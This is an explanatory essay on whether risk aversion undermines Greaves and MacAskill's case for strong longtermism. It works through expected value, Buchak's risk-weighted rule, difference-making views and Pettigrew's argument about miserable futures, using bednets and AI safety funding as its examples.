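# Risk aversion and strong longtermism: Greaves and MacAskill's reply and the challenges to it

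## The objection from risk aversion and how risk aversion is calculated

Longtermism is, roughly, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of the present. Strong longtermism is the further claim that, in the choices that matter most today, effects on the far future are the most important thing about our options. *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, is the best-known defence of the thesis. It is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. Greaves and MacAskill's main argument is that, on average, a small chance of securing a vast future does far more good than a modest benefit now. Critics object that someone who dislikes risk has no reason to choose by averages. Greaves and MacAskill reply that risk aversion does not undermine their case and probably strengthens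 it.

Greaves and MacAskill's thesis is about the most important decisions people face today, such as which career to choose, or how a society or philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause. They claim that in these decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts long after the decision, say a hundred years later. They measure the good an option does against what would have happened if the money had been wasted.

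Greaves and MacAskill judge these benefits *ex ante*, meaning on the information the chooser has before the outcome is known. A donation that ends up achieving nothing can still have been near-best if the odds and the stakes were good enough. Judging benefits this way leaves open how to combine the possible outcomes into one number. For most of the paper they use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. But they also say that the thesis doesn't presuppose this method, so a risk-averse reader can use a different one and check whether the thesis still holds.

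### The numbers at stake

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as the near-term option in their comparison. The nets save a life for around $4,000, or about 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as roughly the most that money can do in the near term, and they leave out any indirect effects the nets might have centuries later.

The far-future side of the calculation depends on how many people are still to come, and Greaves and MacAskill give three estimates. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴ lives, assumes humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives a century. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, can be reached in one way by adding a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity fills the solar system, which would have room for 10²⁷ lives. The main estimate is 10²⁴, and they think even that is too small, since a 0.01% credence in humans filling the Milky Way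 would contribute 10³² lives by itself. Because these estimates are averages, a tiny credence in an enormous population makes up almost all of the total.

Their most favourable example is work on AI safety, meaning research and policy to keep artificial superintelligence from causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or another permanent outcome about as bad or worse). They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion reduces existential risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. At that rate, $100 reduces the risk by one chance in a trillion, and a trillionth of 10²⁴ lives is a trillion lives.

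Expected lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100:

| Use of the money | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Health systems that could stop an extinction-level pandemic | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

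Only AI safety beats bednets in every column, but it is also the row with the least evidence behind it. All the figures are Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions from 2021, and they concede that no hard quantitative evidence guides the one for AI. They relied on expert surveys, in which the median respondent put the risk at about 5%, and used a much lower figure to be conservative. Their AI figure also applies to a field that had very little money at the time, and they say they aren't sure the argument would hold if the world were already spending heavily on such work.

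### The objection

A critic can accept every number in the table and still object to the risk. If a foundation spends $1 billion on bednets, and the returns hold up at that scale (as Greaves and MacAskill assume), it saves about 250,000 people, and there is little doubt that it will save a great many. If it funds AI safety instead, then on the minimum figures above there is a 99.999% chance that the money makes no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. An individual with $10,000 must choose between saving two or three lives and a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Even the benefit of preventing one is uncertain, because most of the expected lives on the larger estimates depend on space settlement, which may never happen.

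Near-term work offers a likely, modest benefit, while far-future work offers a tiny chance of an enormous one. The 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* begins its section on risk with this contrast and admits that one might well suspect that risk aversion favours the near term. People who insure a house give up some expected money for certainty. The objector sees nothing wrong with giving up some expected good for certainty too, particularly when the certain option would save the lives of a quarter of a million people.

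Greaves and MacAskill respond separately to two related worries, ambiguity aversion and "fanaticism". Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities. For example, someone might prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than on an urn whose mix is unknown. The worry about fanaticism concerns very small probabilities. Someone could accept ordinary gambles at their expected value and still refuse to give up a thousand certain lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. Risk aversion is more general than either, and it can affect even a bet on a fair coin, where the probabilities are known and not small.

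### Concave utility

In one example, the choice is between 49 happy lives for sure and an even chance of 100 happy lives or none. The numbers come from Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), where a birdwatcher chooses between a nature reserve with 49 new species to see for certain and another with either 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started.

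The gamble has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is higher than the alternative's 49. Many people would still take the 49, and it is hard to say what mistake they would be making.

The standard way to represent their preference is to average the utilities of the possible totals instead of the totals themselves. The utility function is concave, meaning that each further happy life adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of happy lives, for example, the sure thing has a utility of √49 = 7. The gamble has an expected utility of half of √100, which is 5. A sure 25 lives would also have a utility of 5, so on this scale the gamble is worth only as much as 25 certain lives.

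Concave utility explains caution as a view about how much lives are worth. The philosopher Lara Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, illustrates the problem with this using two coffee drinkers. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. The first drinker can't tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worthless to her. The second drinker would enjoy every cup as much as the last, but wants a very large upside before he'll give up a guaranteed minimum. Concave utility describes the first drinker well, but it can fit the second only by wrongly treating him as uninterested in extra coffee.

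### Buchak's rule

Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the utilities alone and changes the weights. It builds on earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ up to uₙ. Start with the worst, since you are certain to get at least that much. Then add each step up the ranking, multiplied by a weight that depends on your probability of getting at least that far:

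$$REU = u_1 + r(P(\text{at least } u_2))\,(u_2 - u_1) + \dots + r(P(\text{at least } u_n))\,(u_n - u_{n-1})$$

The risk function r turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(x) = x, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = xᵏ with k above 1, an uncertain improvement gets a weight lower than its probability, and the person is risk-averse.

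Let each happy life count equally and set r(x) = x². The 49 certain lives are still worth 49, but the gamble is worth 0 + r(0.5) × (100 − 0) = 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the certain lives are preferred. The good outcome gets a weight of a quarter and the bad one three quarters, though each has a probability of a half. Pettigrew's own argument relies on this extra weight on the worst outcome, which in his case is a long and miserable future. Very little risk aversion is needed to prefer the 49 certain lives. If r(x) = x^k, any k above about 1.03 makes r(0.5) less than 0.49, and the gamble is then worth less than 49.

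Both methods value the gamble at 25 certain lives, so we can't tell from this choice alone which kind of caution a person has. But we can tell if we change the background. Suppose 10,000 happy lives exist whatever happens, and the choice is whether to add 49 for sure or take an even chance of adding 100. Under the square root method, the gamble is now slightly better, because the average of √10,000 and √10,100 is about 100.249, while √10,049 is about 100.245. The square root curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch, so a person who follows it is close to risk-neutral there. Under Buchak's rule, the sure thing is still better, because it is worth 10,000 + 49 and the gamble is worth 10,000 + 25. As Mogensen explains in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2022), someone with a convex risk function (one that curves upward, as x² does) can be risk-averse about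 a good while valuing every unit of it the same.

The case for a second method comes mostly from choices about money. Matthew Rabin proved that concave utility can have absurd implications. If someone who maximises expected utility would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich or poor she was, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

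An older problem comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities to the three sums fits both preferences. If nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 0.1 × u($5 million) to be more than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second requires it to be less. Buchak's rule allows both preferences. Suppose r(x) = x², $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of 2. The 10% chance of $5 million then scores 0.02, compared with 0.0121 for the 11% chance of $1 million. The certain $1 million scores 1, compared with 0.9901 for the gamble.

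Greaves and MacAskill mention both accounts of risk aversion in a note and regard the differences as unimportant for their purposes.

### The rules applied to the billion dollars

Risk aversion can make bednets the better use of the foundation's $1 billion. If averting a catastrophe would save exactly 10¹⁴ lives, the restricted estimate, AI safety saves a billion lives in expectation and bednets save 250,000, a difference of a factor of 4,000. With square-root utility, bednets score 500, while AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a utility of 10 million and so scores 100. With Buchak's rule and r(x) = x², bednets are worth 250,000 lives and AI safety 10,000. Bednets win under Buchak's rule for any exponent k above about 1.72, which is the cautious but not eccentric attitude of someone who would accept saving about 30 lives for certain in place of an even chance of saving 100.

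A bigger expected future may not help the case for AI safety much if the extra lives come from a tiny chance of a huge population. Suppose they come from the one-in-a-billion credence in a full solar system. The expected value of the AI safety work rises ten-thousandfold. But the chance that the money averts a catastrophe and the solar system also fills up is one in 10¹⁴. Under the squared rule, we square that chance and multiply by 10²⁷ lives, which gives a tenth of a life. Someone who was confident of 10¹⁸ future lives, given survival, would get 100 million lives under the same rule, and AI safety would rank first again.

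All of these calculations count only the lives that the foundation's own money saves and ignore risk in the rest of the world. Greaves and MacAskill reject this step.

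## Greaves and MacAskill's reply: the world or one's own difference

Greaves and MacAskill's reply depends on what a risk-averse altruist is averse to. In the 2019 draft, they distinguish two attitudes. One is risk aversion about the world, which concerns how good the world as a whole turns out. Someone with this attitude cares most about avoiding worlds with very little welfare, such as one where humanity soon dies out. If extinction is a long way off, bednets add only a little to total welfare that is already high. So this attitude tends to favour preventing extinction.

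The other attitude, risk aversion about one's own difference, is an aversion to gambles over how much good one's action does. The earlier calculation in which bednets came out ahead of AI safety assumed this attitude. Greaves and MacAskill agree that it tends to favour near-term work, but they call it an unusual kind of risk aversion and, citing James Snowden, say that it seems inappropriate for an altruist. They also think that if strong longtermism is true at all, the best far-future option is probably at least ten times as good as the best near-term one, so only quite extreme aversion would rank the near-term option first.

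House insurance illustrates the distinction. Taken by itself, a policy is a poor gamble, since the owner pays every year and will probably never get anything back. People buy it because it pays out when they would otherwise be ruined. Work on preventing extinction will also probably achieve nothing, but if it succeeds, it does so when everything else has gone wrong.

In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill cut all this to one short paragraph. They write that risk aversion "seems to strengthen the case", because it generally favours mitigating catastrophic risks, and the far-future work they discuss is a way of doing that. The distinction now comes up only in their reply to ambiguity aversion. They think ambiguity aversion is irrational, but add that if an altruist does have it, it seems more appropriate to have it about how the world turns out than about the difference the altruist makes.

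Greaves and MacAskill use the two urns again in their example. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if a ball drawn from the urn of unknown mix is red, and you can add a bet on black from either urn. If you bet on black from the unknown urn, you are certain to win whichever colour comes up, so someone who dislikes unknown odds overall should choose that bet, even though its own odds are unknown.

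### A test with two possible futures

Greaves and MacAskill give no worked example of risk aversion about the world, but a simple one is enough to test the claim. Suppose the world is worth 100 if humanity dies out soon and 10,000 if it doesn't. The first option adds 1 to the value of the world in either case. The second cuts the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The second option raises expected value by 0.001 × 9,900 = 9.9, which is 9.9 times as much as the first.

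Value of the cut, as a multiple of the sure benefit:

| Attitude to risk | Extinction risk of 1% | Extinction risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected value) | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| About the world, square-root utility | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| About the world, Buchak's rule with r(x) = x² | 19.6 | 15.8 |
| About one's difference, Buchak's rule with r(x) = x² | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The last row shows that the two attitudes can give opposite answers. If you are risk averse about the difference you make, the cut is a one-in-1,000 chance of gaining 9,900. Squaring the chance gives the cut a value of 0.0099, compared with 1 for the sure benefit.

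The square-root row gives Greaves and MacAskill less support. The sure benefit also helps people in the doomed world, where welfare is scarce and each unit of it counts about ten times as much. At a 1% risk of extinction this hardly matters, because the doomed world is so unlikely. But once the risk passes about 9%, the cut's advantage is smaller than it would be with no risk aversion at all, as it is at 20%. With a logarithm, which bends more sharply than a square root, the sure benefit becomes the better choice once the risk passes about 46%.

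Buchak's rule is more favourable to the reply. It leaves the value of the sure benefit at 1 and multiplies the value of a small cut in extinction risk by the slope of r at the probability of survival. For r(x) = x², the slope is twice that probability, or 1.98 at a 1% risk and 1.6 at a 20% risk. This form of risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for the cut until the risk reaches about 50%.

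The pattern is similar with the foundation's $1 billion. Suppose there will be 10 billion more lives if humanity dies out soon and 10¹⁴ if it survives. In expected value, AI safety is 4,000 times as good as bednets. With square-root utility applied to the world, the multiple rises to about 7,200 if the total risk of extinction is 0.1%, but falls to about 1,300 if it is 5%. So risk aversion about the world can weaken the case for AI safety, though on these numbers AI safety remains far better than bednets. *On the desire to make a difference*, a later paper by Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), is more careful than the 2021 version. It says one might expect risk aversion about the world to strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes, but that in general it "can go either way". As Pettigrew argues, it can weaken the case if a long miserable future is also possible.

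The 2019 draft also comments on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Greaves and MacAskill find the rule implausible but say that it supports strong longtermism, because the worst outcomes are all ones where most of the long-run future is terrible. This doesn't follow, because maximin ignores probabilities, so making a terrible outcome less likely counts for nothing as long as it remains possible. In the example, the worst outcome is 100 with the cut and 101 with the sure benefit, so maximin favours the sure benefit. It would favour far-future work only if that work could rule out the worst outcome or make it less bad.

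Buchak's rule gets closer to maximin as the exponent k in r(x) = xᵏ rises. With an extinction risk of 20%, the sure benefit ranks above reducing that risk once k reaches about 26. For someone that cautious, an even chance of saving 100 people is worth less than two millionths of a life, so this result does not undermine the reply.

### How extreme the aversion has to be

The fallback claim is about people who are risk averse about the difference they make themselves. We can test it by finding the k at which such a person would prefer bednets to AI safety. The figures below are again not Greaves and MacAskill's, but they use the 2021 assumptions about cost and risk. They treat the lives saved by bednets as certain, and each population estimate as the number of lives saved if a catastrophe is averted. The number in brackets is how many lives saved for certain a person with that k would accept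 in place of an even chance of saving 100.

| Future lives at stake | Donation of $1 billion | Donation of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 3.7 (8 lives) | 2.4 (19 lives) |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 2.5 (17 lives) | 1.8 (30 lives) |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 1.7 (30 lives) | 1.4 (39 lives) |

The claim is right for a society or a large foundation using the main estimate, since few people would choose saving 8 lives for certain over an even chance of saving 100. But it is wrong for an individual using the restricted estimate, because choosing to save 39 lives for certain over the same gamble is only mildly cautious.

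The 2019 draft is mostly about an individual, a philanthropist called Shivani who has $10,000 to give. On its figures, AI safety saves the equivalent of 100,000 lives in expectation and bednets save just under three, a lead of about 35,000 to one. Yet bednets come out ahead once k is above about 1.45. Greaves and MacAskill go from a large lead in expected value to the need for extreme aversion, but the answer also depends on the probability of success:

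$$k = 1 + \frac{\log(\text{lead in expected value})}{\log(1/\text{probability of success})}$$

Shivani's $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe. At those odds, a tenfold lead disappears when k reaches 1.1. The 2019 draft defines risk aversion about one's difference as concave utility, which gives a similar result. If the value of Shivani's difference is the square root of the lives she saves, bednets are more than 500 times as good as AI safety.

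The figures in the $1 billion column also depend on how the larger populations arise. If the average of 10¹⁸ lives comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system, with 10¹⁴ lives otherwise, the break-even k drops from 2.5 to 1.7, the same as on the restricted estimate. For someone who gives humanity a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with 10³⁶ lives, the break-even k is 3.4. So whether the aversion has to be extreme depends partly on how likely one thinks space settlement is.

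Greaves and MacAskill (2021) also concede, in discussing fanaticism, that the probabilities may be too small for an individual donor to act on, even if they aren't too small for society.

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, has a more detailed model. Duffy applied a version of Buchak's rule to the difference a donation makes, and she allowed for the chance that work on existential risk makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose someone will give up saving 10 people for certain to try to save 1,000 only if the attempt has at least a 3% chance of success. (With no risk aversion, 1% would be enough.) Duffy found that a person this cautious shouldn't donate to any of the existential-risk projects she modelled. Their k is about 1.3, which is lower than every figure in the table. Malaria nets still did good at a somewhat higher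 level of caution.

Many of Duffy's inputs are guesses, and this result assumes that a project makes a difference only if it averts a catastrophe. When she counted a reduction in the probability of catastrophe as itself a difference, and gave extra weight to pessimistic estimates of that reduction, the safer kind of existential-risk project did well. When she applied Buchak's rule to the state of the world, the existential-risk projects with long-lasting effects stayed far ahead of malaria nets, as Greaves and MacAskill would expect.

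### Whether the attitude suits an altruist

If ordinary caution about the difference one makes can put bednets first, Greaves and MacAskill's reply depends much more on the claim that an altruist shouldn't have this attitude. The 2019 draft supports that claim with little more than a citation. *On the desire to make a difference*, which they wrote with Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, gives the full argument. It was published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024.

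Greaves and colleagues take a purely benevolent person to be someone who prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. In one of their examples, Evie has $1,000 to give. She accepts that preventing extinction has the higher expected value, but she is drawn to global health because a donation to prevent extinction will almost certainly achieve next to nothing. They say that many real donors reason this way and believe they are being benevolent. They argue that such caution can lead people to choose what is worse by their own standards.

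They call their main example "Swap and sweeten". A coin toss and the donor's choice together determine how good the world is:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Without a donor's help, the world's value will be 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails. A donor who applies the risk function r(x) = x² to her own difference values A at 10 and B at 5.25, so she chooses A. But A leaves the world with an even chance of 10 or 20, and B leaves it with an even chance of 10 or 21. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach 21, so it stochastically dominates A. Greaves and colleagues argue that anyone who simply wants the world to be better must prefer B. Its payoff looks risky when considered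 alone, but it comes on tails, when the world would otherwise be at its worst.

Their second argument is about two donors, Rio and Renzo. Greaves gives a version with simpler numbers in *On the desire to make a difference*, a talk based on the paper. Each donor can fund a safe project that saves two people, or a risky one that saves either five or nobody. One coin toss decides which of the two risky projects succeeds, so the donors are certain to save five people if both take the risk, but only four if both play safe. But each donor's own risky project has an even chance of saving five people, which is worth only as much as saving 1.25 people for certain when r(x) = x². So both play safe, and one more person dies than if both had taken the risk.

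Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat. They prove that a strong form of it can't happen among people who maximise expected utility and have the same utilities and probabilities. They admit that the argument from collective defeat isn't conclusive. In one of their examples, two people who care only about the world also end up with an outcome that is certainly worse, because one is more risk-averse than the other. They suggest that benevolence may require a particular degree of risk aversion, perhaps none, or that cases caused by a difference between people shouldn't count. If benevolence rules out all risk aversion, then risk aversion about the world isn't purely benevolent either.

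Greaves and MacAskill suspect that people like Evie want their lives to be meaningful, and a donation that achieves nothing may seem to add no meaning. They reply that if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent, it makes little sense to look for it in preferences that conflict with benevolence. They don't say that caring about one's own difference is always wrong.

### Defences of caring about one's difference

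Hayley Clatterbuck, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, set out several possible defences in 2024. One is the practical argument that we usually know much more about what a donation will add than about how good the world will be overall, so we may do best for the world by concentrating on what the donation adds. Clatterbuck doubts that this works very often, and it seems weak in the case of extinction. A donor who expects future lives to be good can know that the world will contain much more value if humanity survives, without knowing the total.

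Her other defences treat making a difference as valuable in itself. We give people extra credit for good they actually bring about, much as we blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely. The concern also doesn't have to be self-centred. Suppose a major donor moves millions of dollars from child malnutrition to the welfare of farmed insects, which the donor thinks have a 1% chance of being sentient. We might object that the donor has almost certainly achieved nothing, and this objection has nothing to do with giving our own lives meaning. This is a fair answer to the charge of egoism, but it doesn't help with Rio and Renzo, because an onlooker who wanted each of them to be sure of making a difference would be hoping for four survivors when there could be five.

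Clatterbuck also points out that choosing malaria nets over preventing extinction probably isn't a stochastically dominated choice. It isn't dominated in the example with two futures, because only the sure benefit gives any chance of a world worth 10,001, even though the cut makes a world worth at least 10,000 more likely. "Swap and sweeten" shows that risk aversion about the difference one makes can lead to bad choices, but not that giving to malaria nets is one of them.

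St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, rejects the usual form of the attitude, mainly because it gives special status to doing nothing, but looks for ways to repair it. Suppose that acting and not acting are equally likely to cause a tornado through some unforeseeable chain of events, but each would do so in different circumstances. The usual view still favours inaction, because it compares every option with doing nothing, so only acting can turn out better or worse than that baseline. Almost any action could have side effects of this kind, so the view could recommend doing nothing most of the time.

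One of his repairs is to measure every option against every other, with no fixed starting point. This can favour long shots. For example, one option might save one person for certain, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. Measured against the long shot, the certain option has a tiny chance of saving almost a million fewer lives, and a risk-averse person gives that shortfall a great deal of weight. Another repair is to give very large gains and losses less than proportional weight. St Jules thinks this is more likely to support near-term work. But it does so by limiting how much an enormous future can count, which makes it closer to rejecting fanaticism than to ordinary risk aversion.

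The repair that bears most directly on Greaves and colleagues' argument is to rank each option's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with doing nothing. The worst outcome of acting is then compared with the worst outcome of not acting, and so on up the ranking. In "Swap and sweeten", A now adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 11, so B comes out ahead, as it should. The ranking changes nothing in the example with two futures, where the cut still offers a one-in-1,000 chance of gaining 9,900 and a person with r(x) = x² still prefers the sure benefit. A person can therefore favour near-term work out of caution about the difference they make without ever choosing a stochastically dominated option, although St Jules notes that this repair could support longtermism once the welfare of everyone the donor doesn't affect is included. The repair doesn't prevent collective defeat, because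 Rio and Renzo would still both choose the safe project.

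## Pettigrew's argument: counting miserable futures and other people's attitudes to risk

In the example with two possible futures, extinction was the worst outcome, so risk aversion generally favoured preventing it. But humanity could also survive for a very long time with most people living lives worse than non-existence, which would be worse than extinction. Once we count this long miserable future, preventing extinction makes both the best and the worst outcomes more likely, so a risk-averse person might think it better not to prevent it.

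Greaves and MacAskill consider a simpler version of this worry, in which humanity's future would be bad on average. They accept that reducing the risk of extinction would then no longer be good in expectation, and they base their argument instead on AI catastrophes that leave a large population alive. Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, grants that the future is very good on average but argues that risk aversion can still count against preventing extinction.

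### Four possible futures

In a 2024 paper in *The Monist*, Pettigrew models four possible futures. In the long happy future, 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily happy lives for a billion years. If each year of such a life is worth 1, the total is 10¹⁹. The long miserable future has the same population and duration, and Pettigrew assumes it is as bad as the happy one is good. Between them are extinction within a century, worth 10⁴, and a middling category, worth 10¹¹, for futures that are happy but short or long but mediocre.

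Pettigrew then compares two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. (Pettigrew's text puts the change at "one in ten thousand", but this is a slip, because his formulas and results use one in 100,000.)

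The table shows how much a donation to the Happy Future Fund adds or subtracts through each future. The breakdown uses Pettigrew's numbers but is not his own.

| Future | Value | Probability with no donation | Effect on expected value | Effect under Buchak's rule, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | +1 million | +1.5 million |
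| Extinction | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | | | +1,001 million | −8.9 million |

The donation adds about a billion years of very happy life in expected value. Pettigrew points out that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years. Almost all of the donation's expected gain comes from the long happy future, which is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

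With r(x) = x¹·⁵, the weight of the long happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 30 million, and the benefit of donating to the Happy Future Fund through that future shrinks to about a 200th of what it was. The harm through the long miserable future grows by half. The harm now outweighs the benefit, so donating to the Happy Future Fund is worse than doing nothing, and donating to the Quiet End Foundation is better than doing nothing. A person with this attitude isn't unusually cautious, since they would accept saving about 35 lives for certain in place of an even chance of saving 100.

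Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermists, not as advice to act on. In the published version, he writes that the conclusion seems wrong to him, though he can't identify the mistake. He suggests that the mistake may lie in judging actions only by their consequences, and he hopes that readers will not change what they donate to.

### How much risk aversion the reversal needs

Pettigrew gives no general condition for the reversal, but an approximate one follows from his model. Suppose the best and worst futures are equally good and bad, and ignore the two in between. A small cut in extinction risk raises the probabilities of both long futures by the same proportion. With r(x) = xᵏ, the benefit is then proportional to p(happy)ᵏ, while the harm is almost exactly proportional to p(miserable). Preventing extinction therefore makes things worse when

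$$p(\text{happy})^k < p(\text{miserable}), \quad\text{or}\quad k > \frac{\log p(\text{miserable})}{\log p(\text{happy})}$$

With Pettigrew's probabilities, k has to be above 1.4. Including the middling future raises this only to 1.41. But suppose the long happy future had a 1 in 10 chance and the long miserable one a 1 in 1,000 chance. The happy future would still be 100 times as likely as the miserable one, yet k would now have to exceed about 3. Someone that cautious would accept saving 12 or 13 lives for certain instead of an even chance of saving 100. So a longtermist who thinks survival has a reasonable chance of leading to a long happy future can be quite risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

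The middling future matters more if a long miserable future is less likely than Pettigrew assumes. The middling future is worth far less than the long happy one, but it is nearly certain to happen, so even a very cautious person gives it almost its full weight. If the chance of a long miserable future were one in a billion instead of one in 10 million, k would have to be over 200 to produce the reversal. It is hard to see how anyone could know which of those two probabilities is closer to the truth.

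Pettigrew's result held for any initial probability of extinction when k was at least 1.5. It also held when he varied the donation's effect on that probability from one in 10 million to one in 100. Neither quantity appears in the condition above, so varying them was unlikely to make much difference. The result was more sensitive to changes in the long futures themselves. He supposed that art, science and other achievements might make the happy future better without a matching loss in the miserable one. At k = 1.5 the result held only if these achievements multiplied the value of the happy future by no more than about 2.5, and at k = 1.6 it held up to a factor of about 8.

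He also supposed that both charities improve whatever future humanity has. In effect, each roughly doubles the chance of a long happy future and divides the chance of a long miserable one by some number n. At k = 1.5, the case for the Quiet End Foundation disappears almost as soon as n starts to rise. At k = 1.7 it lasts until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it holds even when n is 9. Pettigrew accepts that the ranking here can be very sensitive to the degree of risk aversion.

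Counting more beings doesn't necessarily help longtermists. Pettigrew points out that a long future with more minds could contain more suffering as well as more happiness, and that the lives of farmed animals have become much worse while human lives have improved. Multiplying the value of every future by the same number doesn't change the ranking of the charities.

### Adopting other people's attitudes

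So far the argument applies only to people who are risk-averse. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by arguing that when our choices could harm others, we should use their attitudes to risk instead of our own.

In the 2022 preprint, Pettigrew imagines eight hikers roped together on a mountain. The leader can attempt a dangerous stretch, where a fall would badly injure the whole group, or take everyone down safely. She has no time to consult the others, but she knows that they all agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, and differ only in their attitudes to risk. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that the more risk-averse people deserve extra weight.

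The published version uses the example of an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic, where the organiser can pay for either air filters or better food. Most guests are risk-averse and would choose the filters. The example supports using the guests' attitudes, but it gives less support to the extra weight, because a simple majority vote would also favour the filters.

Pettigrew starts from Buchak's Risk Principle: when you choose for another person, you should use that person's attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak contrasts risk with taste. You can reasonably buy chocolate ice cream for an acquaintance because most people like it, but you shouldn't impose a risk on them just because most people would take it, since they might belong to a large minority who wouldn't. In a later conference talk, Buchak (2026)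 argued that taking risks for others is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people.

According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. This corresponds to a k of about 2.6, which is more than enough for the reversal on Pettigrew's probabilities but not enough if the two long futures have chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

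Pettigrew finds the Risk Principle too strict. It would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the other person would object. If we extended it to groups, it could stop a government from building nuclear power stations because a few reasonable people were very cautious. He also thinks it should apply only where someone could be harmed. For example, there is nothing wrong with taking a cautious friend to a city that will be either good or wonderful instead of one that is sure to be very good.

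Pettigrew's amended principle combines the risk attitudes of everyone affected and gives more weight to the risk-averse. If we don't know which population our choice will affect, we combine the attitudes within each possible population and then combine the results, again favouring caution. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects this to continue. He concludes that even a risk-neutral donor should probably use a risk-averse function to make this choice.

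Pettigrew's conclusion depends heavily on how we combine people's attitudes to risk. He suggests taking a weighted average of their risk functions, but this makes the conclusion hard to reach. Suppose that some people are risk-neutral and everyone else has r(x) = x². On his numbers, preventing extinction becomes the better choice again once the risk-neutral people have about 2% of the total weight. The long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and squaring this gives 1 in 10 billion, so even a small group of risk-neutral people dominates the average. Pettigrew offers the average only as an illustration. Averaging the exponents instead would avoid the problem, but he gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

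### Consent and people who may never exist

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024), Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. On Buchak's view, a person's attitude to risk is a judgement about how to pursue their goals, not part of what is good for them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh see little reason to defer to such judgements when we are trying to benefit people, unless we are their legal proxies or elected representatives.

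Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hikers case in terms of consent. The leader should turn back because going on would expose people to a serious risk of harm they haven't agreed to. Consent also explains why it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of the same value in cash, even if they might be risk-averse, since the ticket can't hurt them. It also explains why it seems fine to perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if we don't know the patient's general attitude to risk. Pettigrew can handle the raffle by limiting his principle to possible harms, but the operation is harder for him to explain. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that a duty to avoid imposing risks without consent explains our intuitions better than his principle does, not that we really have such a duty. If they are right, the hikers case provides little support for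 Pettigrew's principle.

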